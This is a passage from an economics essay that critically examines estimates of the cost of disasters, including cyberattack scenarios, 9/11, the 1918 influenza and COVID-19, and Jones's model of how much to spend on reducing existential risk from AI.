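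That result depends mostly on the size of the cuts. The loss rose to $7.4 trillion when the team made the cuts 1.5 times as large, and to $8.8 trillion at 1.75 times. It was $15 trillion when the larger cuts came after 24 months of hidden errors instead of 15. Ruffle and colleagues put the cost of the 2007–2008 financial crisis at $20 trillion by the same measure. They estimate the chance of the Sybil event at about 1 in 100 a year, but describe that figure as "not rigorously determined".

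The economic model helps by calculating how a fall in spending in one country reduces exports from another. But the team couldn't use it to estimate whether a corrupted database would reduce spending by 1% or 10%. The team had no similar past event to measure, so it had to use judgement.

### Why indirect losses exceed direct ones

In *Business Blackout* (2015), Lloyd's and the Cambridge centre modelled a cyberattack that destroys 50 generators and cuts power to 93 million people in the north-eastern United States.

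| Length of crisis | Direct losses | US GDP loss over five years | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | $61 billion | $243 billion | 4.0 |
| 3 weeks | $130 billion | $544 billion | 4.2 |
| 4 weeks | $223 billion | $1,024 billion | 4.6 |

The modellers assumed that people in the blacked-out areas would spend and produce half as much as usual. In the mildest version, those areas hold 29.5% of the US population and lose power for an average of 3.78 days, which reduces national consumption for the quarter by 0.61%. The modellers also reduced market confidence by 5%, 10% and 20% in the three versions, round numbers that also look like judgements.

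The ratio rises with the length of the crisis because companies can cope with a short interruption. A factory with a week's stock of parts keeps running when its supplier loses power for three days, but it stops if the blackout lasts two weeks. After a month, some businesses move elsewhere and foreign investors choose other countries.

However, most of the $61 billion is lost sales, which Lloyd's counts as direct losses. If direct loss means only damage and cleanup, as it has here so far, it consists mainly of the damage to 50 generators, and the ratio is far higher than 4. Such ratios are therefore hard to interpret without knowing which losses count as direct.

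The attacks of 11 September 2001 allow a check against a real event. Trout and colleagues put the total loss at about $150 billion in 2026 prices, including $14 billion for lives and $42 billion for property. The remaining $94 billion is lost activity. By this count, the indirect loss was about 1.7 times the direct loss.

That ratio depends heavily on how the deaths are valued. The attacks killed nearly 3,000 people, so $14 billion is less than $5 million per death, about a third of the value of a statistical life that the US health department uses. Using the department's value raises the loss from deaths to about $42 billion and the direct loss to $84 billion, nearly as much as the lost activity.

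Most of the economic activity lost after the September 11 attacks was lost far from the attack sites. According to a University of Southern California news release, one study found that business interruption cost the US economy $109 billion, about 1% of GDP, but that the New York area lost only $14 billion. *The economic impacts of the September 11 terrorist attacks* identifies the main loss elsewhere as a fall in air travel and tourism caused by fear of more attacks. Near the site, many displaced companies limited the loss by continuing to work from other offices. Blomberg and Hess (2009), in *Estimating the Macroeconomic Consequence of 9/11*, found a smaller national effect, a fall of about half a percentage point in GDP growth.

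The indirect loss thus depended more on how the public reacted than on what the attackers destroyed. Rose and Blomberg (2011) point out in *Total Economic Consequences of Terrorist Attacks* that the mix of losses from terrorism differs greatly even from that of other disasters. Frightened people can avoid flying fairly easily, but would find it much harder to avoid electricity or card payments.

### Could a $100 billion AI disaster cost several trillion?

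Trout and colleagues argue that an AI disaster with about $100 billion of direct damage could erase several trillion dollars of US GDP over five years. They suggest this might happen if insurers suddenly withdrew cover for anything involving AI, companies stopped adopting it, regulators clamped down, or investors pulled their money out. They base the claim on the Sybil and blackout scenarios rather than a model of an AI disaster, reasoning that an AI catastrophe might behave like a cyber one.

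The blackout scenario doesn't support a GDP loss as high as $3 trillion. With $100 billion of direct losses, its results imply a GDP loss of a little over $400 billion, and the ratio from the 2001 attacks implies about $170 billion. A $3 trillion loss would require $30 of lost output for each dollar of direct losses.

The Sybil scenario does produce losses in the trillions, but for the whole world, at between 8% and 26% of one year's world GDP. If the US economy, now about $30 trillion a year, lost the same share, the loss would be between $2.4 trillion and $7.8 trillion. Ruffle and colleagues don't total the direct damage, but $100 billion would be about $333,000 for each of Sybil's customers, a believable cost of finding and repairing bad data. An AI model that gave subtly wrong answers to thousands of companies for a year would be fairly similar to Sybil, and Trout and colleagues borrow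 the idea when they warn of an "AI malaise". An AI system that damaged a power grid would be more like the blackout.

If US output would otherwise grow by 2% a year, a disaster would have to keep it 2% below that path for all five years to cost $3.2 trillion. Estimates of the loss from the 2001 attacks range from about 0.5% to 1% of a single year's GDP. The claim therefore requires a disaster with about twice the direct damage of those attacks, in today's prices, to do far more harm to the economy than they did.

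The best reason to think it might is that so much money now depends on AI, whereas air travel had no comparable role in the economy in 2001. Trout and colleagues cite a projection that technology companies will spend about $400 billion a year on AI infrastructure. They note that AI-related companies account for about three-quarters of the S&P 500's returns since the launch of ChatGPT. If a disaster stopped that spending for five years, the United States would lose up to $2 trillion of investment before any wider effects. The loss of GDP would be smaller because companies import many of the chips.

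But the same authors warn that the boom may be a bubble, which disappointing profits could burst without any disaster. If the bubble would have burst a year later anyway, the disaster's cost should include only the GDP lost because the boom ended a year early.

Another reason to doubt the claim is that the lead author's company sells AI insurance. One of the main mechanisms behind the claimed loss is a sudden withdrawal of insurance, and the report's main remedy is a better insurance market. According to a note in the report, only the lead author endorses everything in it, so the many contributors from universities and AI companies may not all accept the figure. The claim could still be true, but it covers only a disaster that "triggers an economic slowdown", a condition that already assumes most of the loss.

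### The loss depends on the forecast

For a storm or a short blackout, the forecast of GDP without the disaster is fairly uncontroversial, because the economy was growing at about its usual rate. That forecast is much harder to choose for an AI disaster, because AI could be both the cause of the disaster and the main reason to expect faster growth.

The invented economy from the first section produces $100 billion this year. Suppose AI has raised its expected growth from 2% to 5%, and an AI disaster then costs 3% of this year's output. The economy produces $102 billion next year instead of $105 billion. Measured growth is 2%, the same as before AI arrived, so the loss is visible only in comparison with the 5% forecast.

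The disagreement grows over a five-year window. If frightened companies stop using AI and growth stays at 2% a year, output is the same in every row of the next table, and only the forecast differs.

| Forecast growth without the disaster | Shortfall in the first year | Five-year GDP loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | $0 | $0 |
| 3% | $1 billion | $16 billion |
| 5% | $3 billion | $49 billion |

Estimates of the five-year loss range from zero to almost half a year's output, and no later statistic could show which is correct. A developer facing lawsuits or new regulation would have reason to prefer the first row, and a seller of protection against AI disasters would prefer the last.

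Figures elsewhere in the report by Trout and colleagues allow a rough check on their claim. They assume 2% growth without AI, and cite an International Monetary Fund estimate that AI will raise US GDP by up to 5.4% over ten years. Spread evenly, that adds about half a percentage point to growth each year. If a disaster wiped out the whole gain, the loss over five years would be about $2.6 trillion. That is close to the "several trillion" they warn of, even though output would not fall below its path without AI. But this loss would be income that people had not yet received. Economists count a dollar of missing growth the same as a dollar of lost wages, though lost wages probably do more harm, since they can force a family to sell its house.

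### What the total leaves out

The $109 billion estimate of interrupted business, like GDP, leaves out the $42 billion of property destroyed in 2001. The $150 billion total includes both, so it isn't a GDP loss and can't be compared directly with the five-year figures for cyberattacks.

Rebuilding counts as output, so GDP can also make a country look better off than it is. If the builders who replace a burnt office tower would otherwise have been idle, GDP rises by roughly the cost of the tower. If they would otherwise have built a school, GDP stays the same even though the country goes without that school.

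The 2001 attacks on the two World Trade Center towers cost an estimated $83 billion in direct and indirect losses, in 2001 dollars, according to a US Office of Justice Programs summary of a review of studies. Insurance, federal payments and increased economic activity would probably cover about $67 billion of this. Insurance and federal payments move the loss to insurers and taxpayers rather than reducing it. Increased activity brings new income, but much of that activity probably goes to replacing what was destroyed.

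Repairs would usually raise GDP less after an attack that corrupts data than after one that destroys buildings. If a company pays consultants $1 million to clean its records, the consultants' output rises by $1 million, but the company's own contribution to GDP falls by the same amount, because statisticians subtract what a business buys from other businesses. New software and computers are not subtracted, because they count as investment.

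A world total also doesn't show who bears the losses. In the payment scenario, Lloyd's estimates a loss of $1,128 billion for North America and $42 billion for Africa. If Africa's loss doubled, the world total would rise by only 1.2%, even though the extra loss would fall on people who can least afford it. National totals have the same problem, because a shopkeeper who goes bankrupt and a bank that earns slightly less can contribute equal amounts to the GDP loss.

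Deaths have almost no effect on the estimated losses. *Business Blackout* expects death rates to rise during the power cut, as water becomes contaminated and medical equipment fails at home, but its $243 billion total includes no value for those lives. At the health department's value of a statistical life, that total is equivalent to about 17,000 deaths. In the volcano scenario, Lloyd's considers the loss of life serious for nearby communities but limited to one area, and expects the wider effects to come from disrupted trade. An eruption near a big city that killed 100,000 people would cost another $1.4 trillion at the US value, nearly as much as the average loss of output in the scenario.

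## Pandemics measured in lost output and in lives

Leaving deaths out of a GDP total greatly understates the cost of a pandemic, because the value of the lives lost can be many times the lost output, though it hardly changes the estimated cost of a corrupted database. A pandemic that reduces GDP only as much as a mild recession can rank as the worst disaster in a century when the deaths are counted.

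### The influenza of 1918 to 1920

Barro, Ursúa and Weng (2020), in *The Coronavirus and the Great Influenza Pandemic*, estimate that the Great Influenza killed about 40 million people, or 2.1% of the world's population. Death rates varied widely across the 48 countries in their data. India lost 5.2% of its people and accounted for more than 40% of all the deaths. The United States lost 0.5%, or about 550,000 people, and Australia, which quickly imposed a quarantine, lost 0.3%.

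By this count, Martin and Pindyck's figure of 4 to 5% for Europe and the United States, quoted earlier, is far too high, since no European country on the list lost more than 1.9%. A misplaced decimal point may explain the error. They cite an estimate of 6.5% for the United States, whereas researchers writing on the history website Bunk give 0.66%. Martin and Pindyck also put the American death rate in the 1957 pandemic at 0.64%, for 116,000 deaths, which would mean a population of only 18 million.

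Martin and Pindyck say that the 1918 pandemic had a minimal impact on GDP, but Barro and colleagues find a larger one. Barro's team compared yearly growth in output per person across 42 countries from 1901 to 1929 to see whether growth fell further where influenza killed more people. They used each country's combat deaths to separate out the effect of the First World War, which was possible because many countries that had influenza stayed out of the war. For every 1% of the population that influenza killed, output per person fell by about 3%. At the world's death rate, their estimates imply that output fell by 6% and consumption by 8%.

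The 95% confidence interval for the estimated 6% fall in output runs from about 1% to 11%. Barro and colleagues describe the 6% as the effect in a typical country, but India pulls up the world's death rate. The median country in their list lost about 1% of its people, which implies a fall in output of about 3%. PRIME, a British economics group, argues that the GDP statistics for Europe and North America don't support a decline as large as 6%.

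For the United States, the two accounts conflict less than they seem to. At the American death rate of 0.52%, the method of Barro and colleagues gives a fall in output of only 1.5%. US output fell 12% between 1918 and 1921, but the steepest fall, 6%, came in 1921, well after most of the deaths. The researchers writing on Bunk found a sharp and persistent decline in the American areas that the influenza hit hardest. Because they compared some areas with others, their finding could be true even if the national effect was small.

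HHS values a life at $14.1 million, about 160 years of US output per person. At that ratio, losing 0.52% of the population is equivalent to losing 83% of a year's output, more than fifty times the 1.5% fall in output. Measured by lost output alone, the slump of 1921 was four times as bad as the influenza.

The gap would be much smaller if the loss of output were permanent. A permanent 1.5% fall would add up to about half a year's output, assuming the economy grows at 2% and future money is discounted at 5%. Barro and colleagues tested whether growth sped up in the eight years after the deaths, as it would in a recovery, but their data fit a full recovery and a permanent loss about equally well.

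### Why survivors can become richer

In a farming economy, output per person can rise after a mass death because each survivor has more good land. Suppose 300 peasants harvest 300 tons of grain a year and a plague kills 100 of them. The survivors abandon the worst fields and share the best, so the harvest falls only to 240 tons. Total output drops by 20%, but output per person rises from 1 ton to 1.2 tons.

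Something like this happened after the Black Death, which killed at least a third of Europe's people in the mid-fourteenth century. Workers were suddenly scarce, and in 1351 the English Parliament passed a law to hold wages at pre-plague levels. It failed in the long run, and by the mid-fifteenth century the real wages of English labourers had roughly doubled. Martin and Pindyck cite a 2013 study by Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth among works showing that plagues can raise welfare over time. Voigtländer and Voth argue that survivors, now richer, bought more goods from towns, and that crowded towns, trade and war then kept death rates high enough to prevent a quick recovery in population.

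The same effect in 1918 would have been tiny. If land, buildings and machines account for a third of output, the loss of 2.1% of workers raises output per survivor by only 0.7%, and illness and disruption can easily outweigh that gain. The influenza was also unusual in killing many healthy young adults, whose deaths reduce output most. A disease that killed only retired people would raise output per person at once, without anyone producing more.

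Measuring output per survivor therefore makes a mass death look better the less the victims produced. Measuring total output avoids this, but it still values the 100 dead peasants at only the 60 tons of grain lost from the harvest.

### The $16 trillion estimate for COVID-19

In October 2020, the Harvard economists David Cutler and Lawrence Summers added together the losses in output and in lives for the United States. In *The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus* (2020), they put the cost of the pandemic at $16 trillion, or about 90% of a year's GDP. They assumed that the country would largely contain the virus by the autumn of 2021. The calculations are in the *Appendix to “The COVID-19 Pandemic and the $16 Trillion Virus”*.

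| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Lost output, 2020–2030 | Gap between two official forecasts | $7.6 trillion |
| Deaths | 625,000 × $7 million | $4.4 trillion |
| Lasting illness | 3.2 million survivors × 1/3 × 35% × $7 million | $2.6 trillion |
| Anxiety and depression | 79 million adults × $20,000 | $1.6 trillion |
| Total | | $16.1 trillion |

The lost output is the difference between the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts before and after COVID-19 arrived. The yearly gap shrinks from $1.5 trillion in 2020 to about $0.25 trillion in 2030. Summed over five years, as Lloyd's does, the loss would have been $5.4 trillion. The forecasts are in 2012 dollars, and converting them to 2020 prices would add about $1 trillion.

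Cutler and Summers started from a provisional count of about 190,000 deaths and assumed that 5,000 people a week would keep dying for another year, which gave a total of about 450,000 deaths from COVID-19. They added 40% for extra deaths from other causes, such as untreated illness. They deliberately chose a cautious value of $7 million per death, and using $10 million would have raised their whole estimate to about $19 trillion.

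The third item covers people who survive a severe case. Data from SARS, a related disease that spread in 2003, suggested a third of them would have lasting complications. Cutler and Summers assumed people with these complications would lose 35% of their quality of life, a figure from studies of chronic lung disease. Each therefore counts as 35% of a death, or $2.45 million.

The last item is based on a rise in the share of adults with symptoms of anxiety or depression, from 11% in early 2019 to 41% in July 2020. The two figures come from different surveys, which may explain some of the rise. Cutler and Summers assumed that each of the 79 million additional adults with symptoms lost a fifth of a year of good health, and valued a full year at $100,000.

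That last value doesn't fit well with the value they put on a death. At $100,000 a year, $7 million equals 70 years of good health, but about 58% of the victims counted in the appendix were 75 or older. If the average victim lost ten years, the deaths would cost $0.6 trillion at $100,000 a year, or $1.25 trillion at $200,000, the top of Cutler and Summers's range. Most US agencies would still use the full VSL, which makes the total more than $3 trillion higher.

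Counting lives also changed the policy advice. Cutler and Summers calculated that 100,000 tests, costing $6 million, would prevent about 14 deaths and 33 severe cases if people who tested positive isolated themselves. They valued this benefit at $176 million, about 30 times the cost of the tests. None of it is extra output, so a ministry that counted only GDP would have seen no return on the tests.

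Cutler said in the Harvard Gazette's *What might COVID cost the U.S.?* (2020) that the total would rise with a spike in deaths and fall if most people took an effective vaccine. Both happened, which raised the value of the deaths and lowered the lost output. The official US count of COVID-19 deaths has since passed 1.1 million, which at $7 million each comes to $7.7 trillion. Output recovered much faster than forecasters expected and was near its pre-pandemic path by 2023. The forecast that Cutler and Summers used included $3.9 trillion of losses from 2023 onwards. Without these, the lost output is at most $3.7 trillion, about half the value of the deaths.

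The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, has since added two costs that Cutler and Summers left out. It estimates that school closures and other disruption to education will cost pupils between $0.8 trillion and $1.7 trillion over their lives, in present value. It also adds $0.5 trillion to $1.4 trillion for the $4.6 trillion of government relief. It counts only a fraction of the relief because most of it just moved money between people.

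### Adding deaths to the Lloyd's scenario

In December 2024, Lloyd's and the Cambridge Centre for Risk Studies estimated that a future pandemic would cost the world $13.6 trillion over five years. This is the average across three levels of severity, with losses ranging from $7.3 trillion to $41.7 trillion, or 1.1% to 6.4% of world GDP. The estimate includes no value for lives lost. Lloyd's attributes most of the loss to lockdowns and travel restrictions.

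The brochure *Human pandemic* describes the three levels by how deadly the disease is, using the case fatality rate, which is the share of diagnosed people who die. The rate is under 1% for the severe level, which resembles COVID-19, and over 5% for the extreme level, which has no precedent. The major level is a local outbreak such as SARS.

For a rough estimate of deaths, we assume that 30% of the world's 8.2 billion people catch the disease and that 0.5% of them die at the severe level and 5% at the extreme level. This probably overstates the deaths, because many infected people never get a diagnosis. To value each life, we can keep the American ratio of 160 years of output per person. World output per person is about $16,000 a year, which gives a VSL of about $2.5 million.

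| Level | Deaths assumed | Value of the deaths | GDP loss given by Lloyd's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | 1,000 | $2.5 billion | $7.3 trillion |
| Severe | 12 million | $30 trillion | Between the other two |
| Extreme | 120 million | $300 trillion | $41.7 trillion |

At the extreme level, the deaths are worth about seven times the lost output, while at the major level the lost output is worth nearly 3,000 times the deaths. The extreme pandemic is about six times as bad as the major one by lost GDP, but more than 100,000 times as bad by the value of the deaths. The extreme death toll is conceivable, since the death rate of 1918 would kill 160 million people today, according to Barro, Ursúa and Weng (2022), in *Macroeconomics of the Great Influenza Pandemic, 1918–1920*.

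How much deaths would add to the $13.6 trillion average depends on the weight of the extreme level. Lloyd's announcement doesn't give the weights, but the average limits them. The extreme level can have at most about 18% of the weight, because with any more the average would exceed $13.6 trillion even if the other two levels both cost only $7.3 trillion. By similar reasoning, the severe and extreme levels together must have at least 18%. Deaths would therefore add between about $5 trillion and $80 trillion to the average, which would raise Lloyd's total by 40% at the low end and multiply it by nearly seven at the high end.

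Some readers will object to valuing an average life at $2.5 million and an American one at $14.1 million. Using the American figure for everyone would value the deaths at the extreme level at about $1,700 trillion, or 13 years of world output, more than the world could pay. Scaling the value to income keeps the total within what people could afford, but counts a death in a poor country for less than one in a rich country.

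The major level's $7.3 trillion loss is also hard to reconcile with its historical example, SARS. The loss is close to what the Congressional Budget Office expected COVID-19 to cost the United States over a decade, and far more than SARS cost. Lloyd's expected loss of $396 billion implies a 2.9% chance that any of the three levels occurs within five years, but SARS, the related disease MERS and COVID-19 all appeared within about 20 years. Either Lloyd's means something much rarer and more disruptive than SARS, or its probability is too low.

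### Deaths as a fall in consumption

Martin and Pindyck convert deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption rather than adding two separate totals. In their model, economic disasters permanently cut everybody's consumption by the same percentage, while deadly ones kill people at random and leave the survivors' consumption unchanged.

The conversion needs a measure of how much worse it is to die than to be poor. In the model, a person who consumes *C* has a yearly utility of

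*u(C)* = *C*^(1 − *η*) ÷ (1 − *η*)

where *η* measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value, the same quantity as *γ* in the earlier formula for interest rates. Martin and Pindyck mostly set it to 3. Treating death as zero consumption doesn't work, because utility then falls to minus infinity and no amount of money could compensate for any risk. Treating death as zero utility is too mild. When *η* is 2, a person who normally consumes 1 unit has a utility of −1, so a fall in utility to zero would be an improvement. Even if we count the loss as one unit of utility, a 75% cut in consumption costs three units, and most people would rather be poor than dead.

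Martin and Pindyck therefore take the loss from the VSL. They set it at *s* = 7 times lifetime consumption. If normal consumption is 1, each death then costs *s* units of utility. When a fraction *f* of the population dies, the loss is *s* × *f* per person, and the cut in everyone's consumption that would be equally bad is

*x* = 1 − [1 + *s f*(*η* − 1)]^(−1 ÷ (*η* − 1))

With *η* at 3, the equivalent cut in consumption is 1 − 1 ÷ √(1 + 2*sf*). If 5% of the population dies, 2*sf* is 0.7 and the cut is 23%.

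| Disaster | Share who died | Equivalent cut in everyone's consumption | What happened to output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, United States | 0.33% | 2.2% | Near its earlier path by 2023 |
| 1918 influenza, United States | 0.52% | 3.4% | Fell by about 1.5% |
| 1918 influenza, world | 2.1% | 12% | Fell by about 6% |
| Martin and Pindyck's example | 5% | 23% | No change, by assumption |
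| Black Death, Europe | At least 33% | At least 58% | Rose over the next century |

The third column shows a lasting loss, like the deaths, whereas the falls in output may have been temporary. In the last row, the two measures show changes in opposite directions. Martin and Pindyck rule out this kind of gain by assuming that survivors consume no more than before and that deaths are purely bad. They admit that economists and philosophers disagree on the social value of more or fewer people.

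They then calculate society's willingness to pay (WTP) to remove the threat of pandemics, as a share of each year's consumption. In their lower-risk case, a pandemic has a 2% chance of striking each year and kills 4% of the population on average, for an expected toll of 0.08% of the population a year. A death costs seven times a lifetime's consumption, and at the model's net discount rate of about 5%, all future consumption is worth about 20 years of today's. A death therefore costs about 140 years of consumption, and 0.08% of that is about 11% of a year's consumption. The exact formula gives about 10%. If the yearly chance is 4% and recessions are more harmful, WTP rises to 18%.

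A large part of this comes from the threat of economic disasters. Without it, the net discount rate would be 8%, future consumption would be worth only 12.5 years of today's, and WTP would fall to about 6%. People who expect to be poorer value avoiding further harm more. Because of this "background risk", as Martin and Pindyck call it, the WTP figures for the two threats can't be added together. In the lower-risk case, society would pay about 23% of consumption to remove economic disasters and 10% to remove pandemics, but only about 29% to remove both.

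Economic disasters rank above pandemics here partly because Martin and Pindyck assume the lost consumption never comes back. They cite research showing that countries on average regain about half of the GDP they lose, so the 23% is probably too high.

The 10% figure for pandemics depends on the death rate that looks like a mistake. If the average pandemic kills 2.1% of the population, the world's rate in 1918, WTP falls to about 5%. At the American rate of 0.52%, it is about 1.4%. Even 1.4% would have been almost $200 billion a year in the United States in 2018, when the budget of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was about $8 billion. Lowering *s* from 7 to 3 cuts these figures roughly in half. Martin and Pindyck consider a lower *s* reasonable because the VSL is estimated from small risks to individuals and probably overstates what a society would pay to prevent deaths on a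 large scale.

WTP is also only the most that society would pay, and prevention may cost far less. Martin and Pindyck cite several studies that found governments could greatly reduce the risk of pandemics, though not eliminate it, for much less than these amounts.

### An AI-assisted biological attack

The California, New York and Illinois laws include expert-level help from AI with a biological weapon in their definitions of catastrophic risk. A biological attack would be more likely to reach the laws' threshold for deaths and injuries than their threshold for property damage.

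The pandemic estimates don't measure how much AI adds to the risk. Martin and Pindyck base their probabilities mainly on past pandemics, although they quote a warning from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention that includes bioterrorism. Lloyd's describes the escape of a bioengineered disease that resists treatment as a worst case, but doesn't mention AI. Their methods can still be used to price an increase in the risk once someone has estimated it.

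The 1918 pandemic killed 2.1% of the world's population. Suppose AI models raised the yearly chance of a pandemic that deadly from 2% to 2.1%. In Martin and Pindyck's model, society's willingness to pay to avert such pandemics would rise by about a quarter of 1% of consumption, or more than $30 billion a year at the United States' 2018 level of consumption. If a government counted only the expected loss of output, and output recovered after a year, it would value avoiding the extra risk at about $1.3 billion a year. It would then reject any safeguard that cost more, including many that would save enough lives to be well worth the money.

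## Human extinction priced by the value of a statistical life

Economists can price human extinction as they would a pandemic, by multiplying the deaths by the value of a statistical life (VSL). The product is so large that even a tiny probability of extinction can seem to justify heavy spending. But the evidence behind the VSL comes from small risks, and it is unclear how far beyond them the figure applies.

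### Posner's price for a collider accident

The American judge Richard Posner put a price on human extinction in his book *Catastrophe: Risk and Response* (2004). One of his cases was a particle collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, near New York, that smashes heavy atomic nuclei together. Parson (2007) explains in *The Big One*, a review of the book, that a collision might produce a "strangelet", a speck of matter containing particles called strange quarks. If the strangelet were stable and negatively charged, both of which physicists think highly unlikely, it would fuse with nearby nuclei and convert them, possibly until the whole Earth was a sphere about 100 metres across.

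Physicists had faced a similar question before. Kapusta (2008), in *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks*, describes a committee at Lawrence Berkeley Laboratory in California that met behind closed doors to consider whether an accelerator could create a dense form of matter that would swallow the planet. The committee produced a one-page report in 1979. The experiments went ahead, and the director's office later had no record of the report.

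Posner wanted a federal agency to compare the costs and benefits of such projects. He put the cost of human extinction at $600 trillion, according to a hostile review in Mises Daily. That is about $100,000 for each of the roughly 6 billion people then alive. In a talk covered by the magazine Reason, he valued American lives at $7 million each and put the loss from an asteroid that killed 1.5 billion people at $3,000 trillion, or $2 million a life. He may have chosen the lower figure out of caution, but it makes his estimate for the death of all humanity a fifth of his estimate for the death of a quarter of it.

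The probability was even less certain than the price. Two teams of physicists put an upper limit on the risk by reasoning that cosmic rays have struck the Moon throughout its existence without destroying it. The table shows their results, as Parson reports them, multiplied by Posner's $600 trillion.

| Estimate | Upper limit on the yearly risk | Upper limit on the expected loss per year |
|---|---|---|
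| CERN, the European physics laboratory | 1 in 500 million | $1.2 million |
| Brookhaven, main case | 1 in 500,000 | $1.2 billion |
| Brookhaven, pessimistic case | 1 in 50,000 | $12 billion |
| Brookhaven, optimistic case | 1 in 500 billion | $1,200 |

These are upper bounds, and the true risk may be zero. Posner's book gives an expected toll of 600 deaths, which implies a probability of about 1 in 10 million. When a writer for The Harvard Crimson, a student newspaper, asked Harvard's particle physicists whether that toll was right, they unanimously said no. Parson agreed with Posner that such risks deserve more attention, but thought his cost-benefit framework was thinly developed and unevenly applied.

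Posner also considered superintelligent machines that attack or enslave people. He set them aside because they would require decades of scientific advance.

### From COVID-19 to 5% of GDP

Two decades later, the Stanford economist Charles Jones used the VSL to price the risk that AI causes human extinction. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025) starts with COVID-19. The United States in effect spent nearly 4% of GDP on the pandemic through reduced economic activity, and the disease killed about 0.3% of the population. Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade is at least that high, so Jones suggests that similar spending might be worthwhile.

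Jones acknowledges that the comparison is loose. The 0.3% is the share of people who died despite the lost activity, so it doesn't show how many deaths the 4% prevented. GDP per person is about $85,000, so a 4% loss is $3,400 per person. At a VSL of $10 million, that loss was worthwhile if it cut the average person's risk of death by at least 0.034 percentage points, about a ninth of the 0.3%. Jones does not claim that 4% was the right amount. In an earlier paper with Robert Hall and Peter Klenow, he estimated that society would have paid 28% of GDP to avoid the pandemic altogether, assuming that it would kill 0.44% of people.

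His second argument uses the VSL directly. If a life is worth $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year's GDP per person. But the VSL covers the rest of a person's life, perhaps 40 years or more, so people could pay in instalments. Spread over two decades, $100,000 comes to $5,000 a year, or somewhat more than 5% of GDP per person. Over one decade, it would be about twice that.

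This is the value of removing the whole risk. How much to spend also depends on how much risk each dollar removes, and Jones built a model to work that out.

### The model

People receive an income *y* for a period of *T* years. They spend *x* of it on reducing the risk and consume the rest, *c*. At the end of the period, extinction happens with probability *δ(x)*, which falls as spending rises. People choose *x* to make the following as large as possible:

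*u(c)* + [1 − *δ(x)*] *βV*

Here *u(c)* is the utility of consumption during the period, *V* is the utility of life afterwards, and *β* is a discount factor slightly below one. At the best level of spending, the utility lost by giving up one more dollar equals the utility gained from the lower risk. Jones rearranges this condition into

*s* ÷ (1 − *s*) = *E* × *δ(x)* × *βV* ÷ [*u′(c) c*]

where *s* is the share of income spent on safety, *u′(c)* is the utility of one more dollar of consumption, and *E* is the percentage fall in the risk when spending rises by 1%. The last term is the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption. A VSL of $10 million divided by yearly consumption of $56,000 gives about 180. Jones considers 0.01 a cautious value for *E*, and with a 1% risk the right-hand side is 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%. But *E* depends on how much people already spend,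 and it is zero if they spend nothing, so this formula can't show whether to start spending at all.

To settle that, Jones specifies how spending reduces the risk:

*δ(x)* = (1 − *φ*)*δ₀* + *φδ₀* exp(−*αx*)

The risk without any spending is *δ₀*, and *φ* is the share of it that money can remove. The first dollars remove the most risk, and *α* sets how quickly the returns fall. Jones sets *α* by choosing a more intuitive number, *ξ*, the share of the removable risk that spending a full year's GDP would eliminate. In his baseline case, the risk is 1%, money can remove half of it, a year's GDP would eliminate half of the removable part, and the period is ten years. Spending a year's GDP would therefore reduce the risk from 1% to 0.75%. None of these values comes from data on AI, because no such data exist.

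Baseline optimal spending is 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random inputs. The risk varied from 0% to 2%, the removable share from 0% to 100%, *ξ* from 0% to 99%, the VSL from $5 million to $15 million, and the period from 5 to 20 years. Optimal spending averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%. When the risk could be as high as 10%, the average rose to 20.7%. These results all ignore future generations.

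Spending is zero when the risk is small or when money does little to reduce it. Jones's approximate rule is that people should spend nothing if

*ξ* × *T* × WTP < 1

where WTP, the willingness to pay, is the value of eliminating all of the removable risk, in years of GDP. In the baseline it is 0.6, so the left side is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6, or 3. If spending were five times less effective, or the removable share five times smaller, it would be 0.6 and the best amount would be zero. The same is true if the initial risk is 0.1% instead of 1%.

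### A problem with the costs

Jones's own figures suggest that the model greatly understates the cost of safety. In the baseline, eliminating all of the removable risk is worth 0.6 years of GDP. But spending 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of GDP and removes only two-thirds of that risk.

The cause seems to be a mismatch of units. The model, which values life in years of consumption, counts the cost of giving up 15.8% for only one year but the safety gained from ten years of such spending. The simpler calculation, which spread $100,000 over two decades, doesn't have this problem. The first column of figures in the next table shows Jones's results, and the other two follow from his inputs.

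| Case | Optimal spending, share of GDP per year | Total cost, in years of GDP | Value of the risk removed, in years of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Money can remove only 20% of the risk | 5.9% | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| A year's GDP eliminates only 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.8 | 0.1 |
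| Period of 20 years | 10.2% | 2.0 | 0.3 |
| Counting one future generation | 29.5% | 3.0 | 2.0 |

The cost exceeds the benefit in every row. If people pay in every year of the period, *T* drops out of the rule, and the baseline gives 0.5 × 0.6, or 0.3. Spending a year's GDP would buy safety worth only about 0.3 years of GDP, so the best amount to spend is zero.

Large spending is then justified only if the risk is higher or can be reduced more effectively. With Jones's other baseline values, the first dollar of spending is worthwhile only if the initial risk exceeds about 2.4%. At a 5% risk, the best amount to spend is about 8% of GDP a year. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk from AI was 5% or 10%, depending on the question.

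Jones presented the same results in August 2025, but the slides end with a more modest claim, that it is easy to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or $100 billion a year. The spending can be justified without the model. Over ten years, it would cost each American about $2,900, which is worth paying at a VSL of $10 million if it lowers the risk of death by 0.03 percentage points, or 3% of a 1% risk.

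The Australian minister Andrew Leigh cites the larger figure, "above 8 per cent", as Jones's baseline result in the Treasury's *Address at Giblin Lecture, University of Tasmania* (2026), a lecture on the economics of human extinction. The figure is the average of the simulations, not the baseline.

### How much risk is growth worth?

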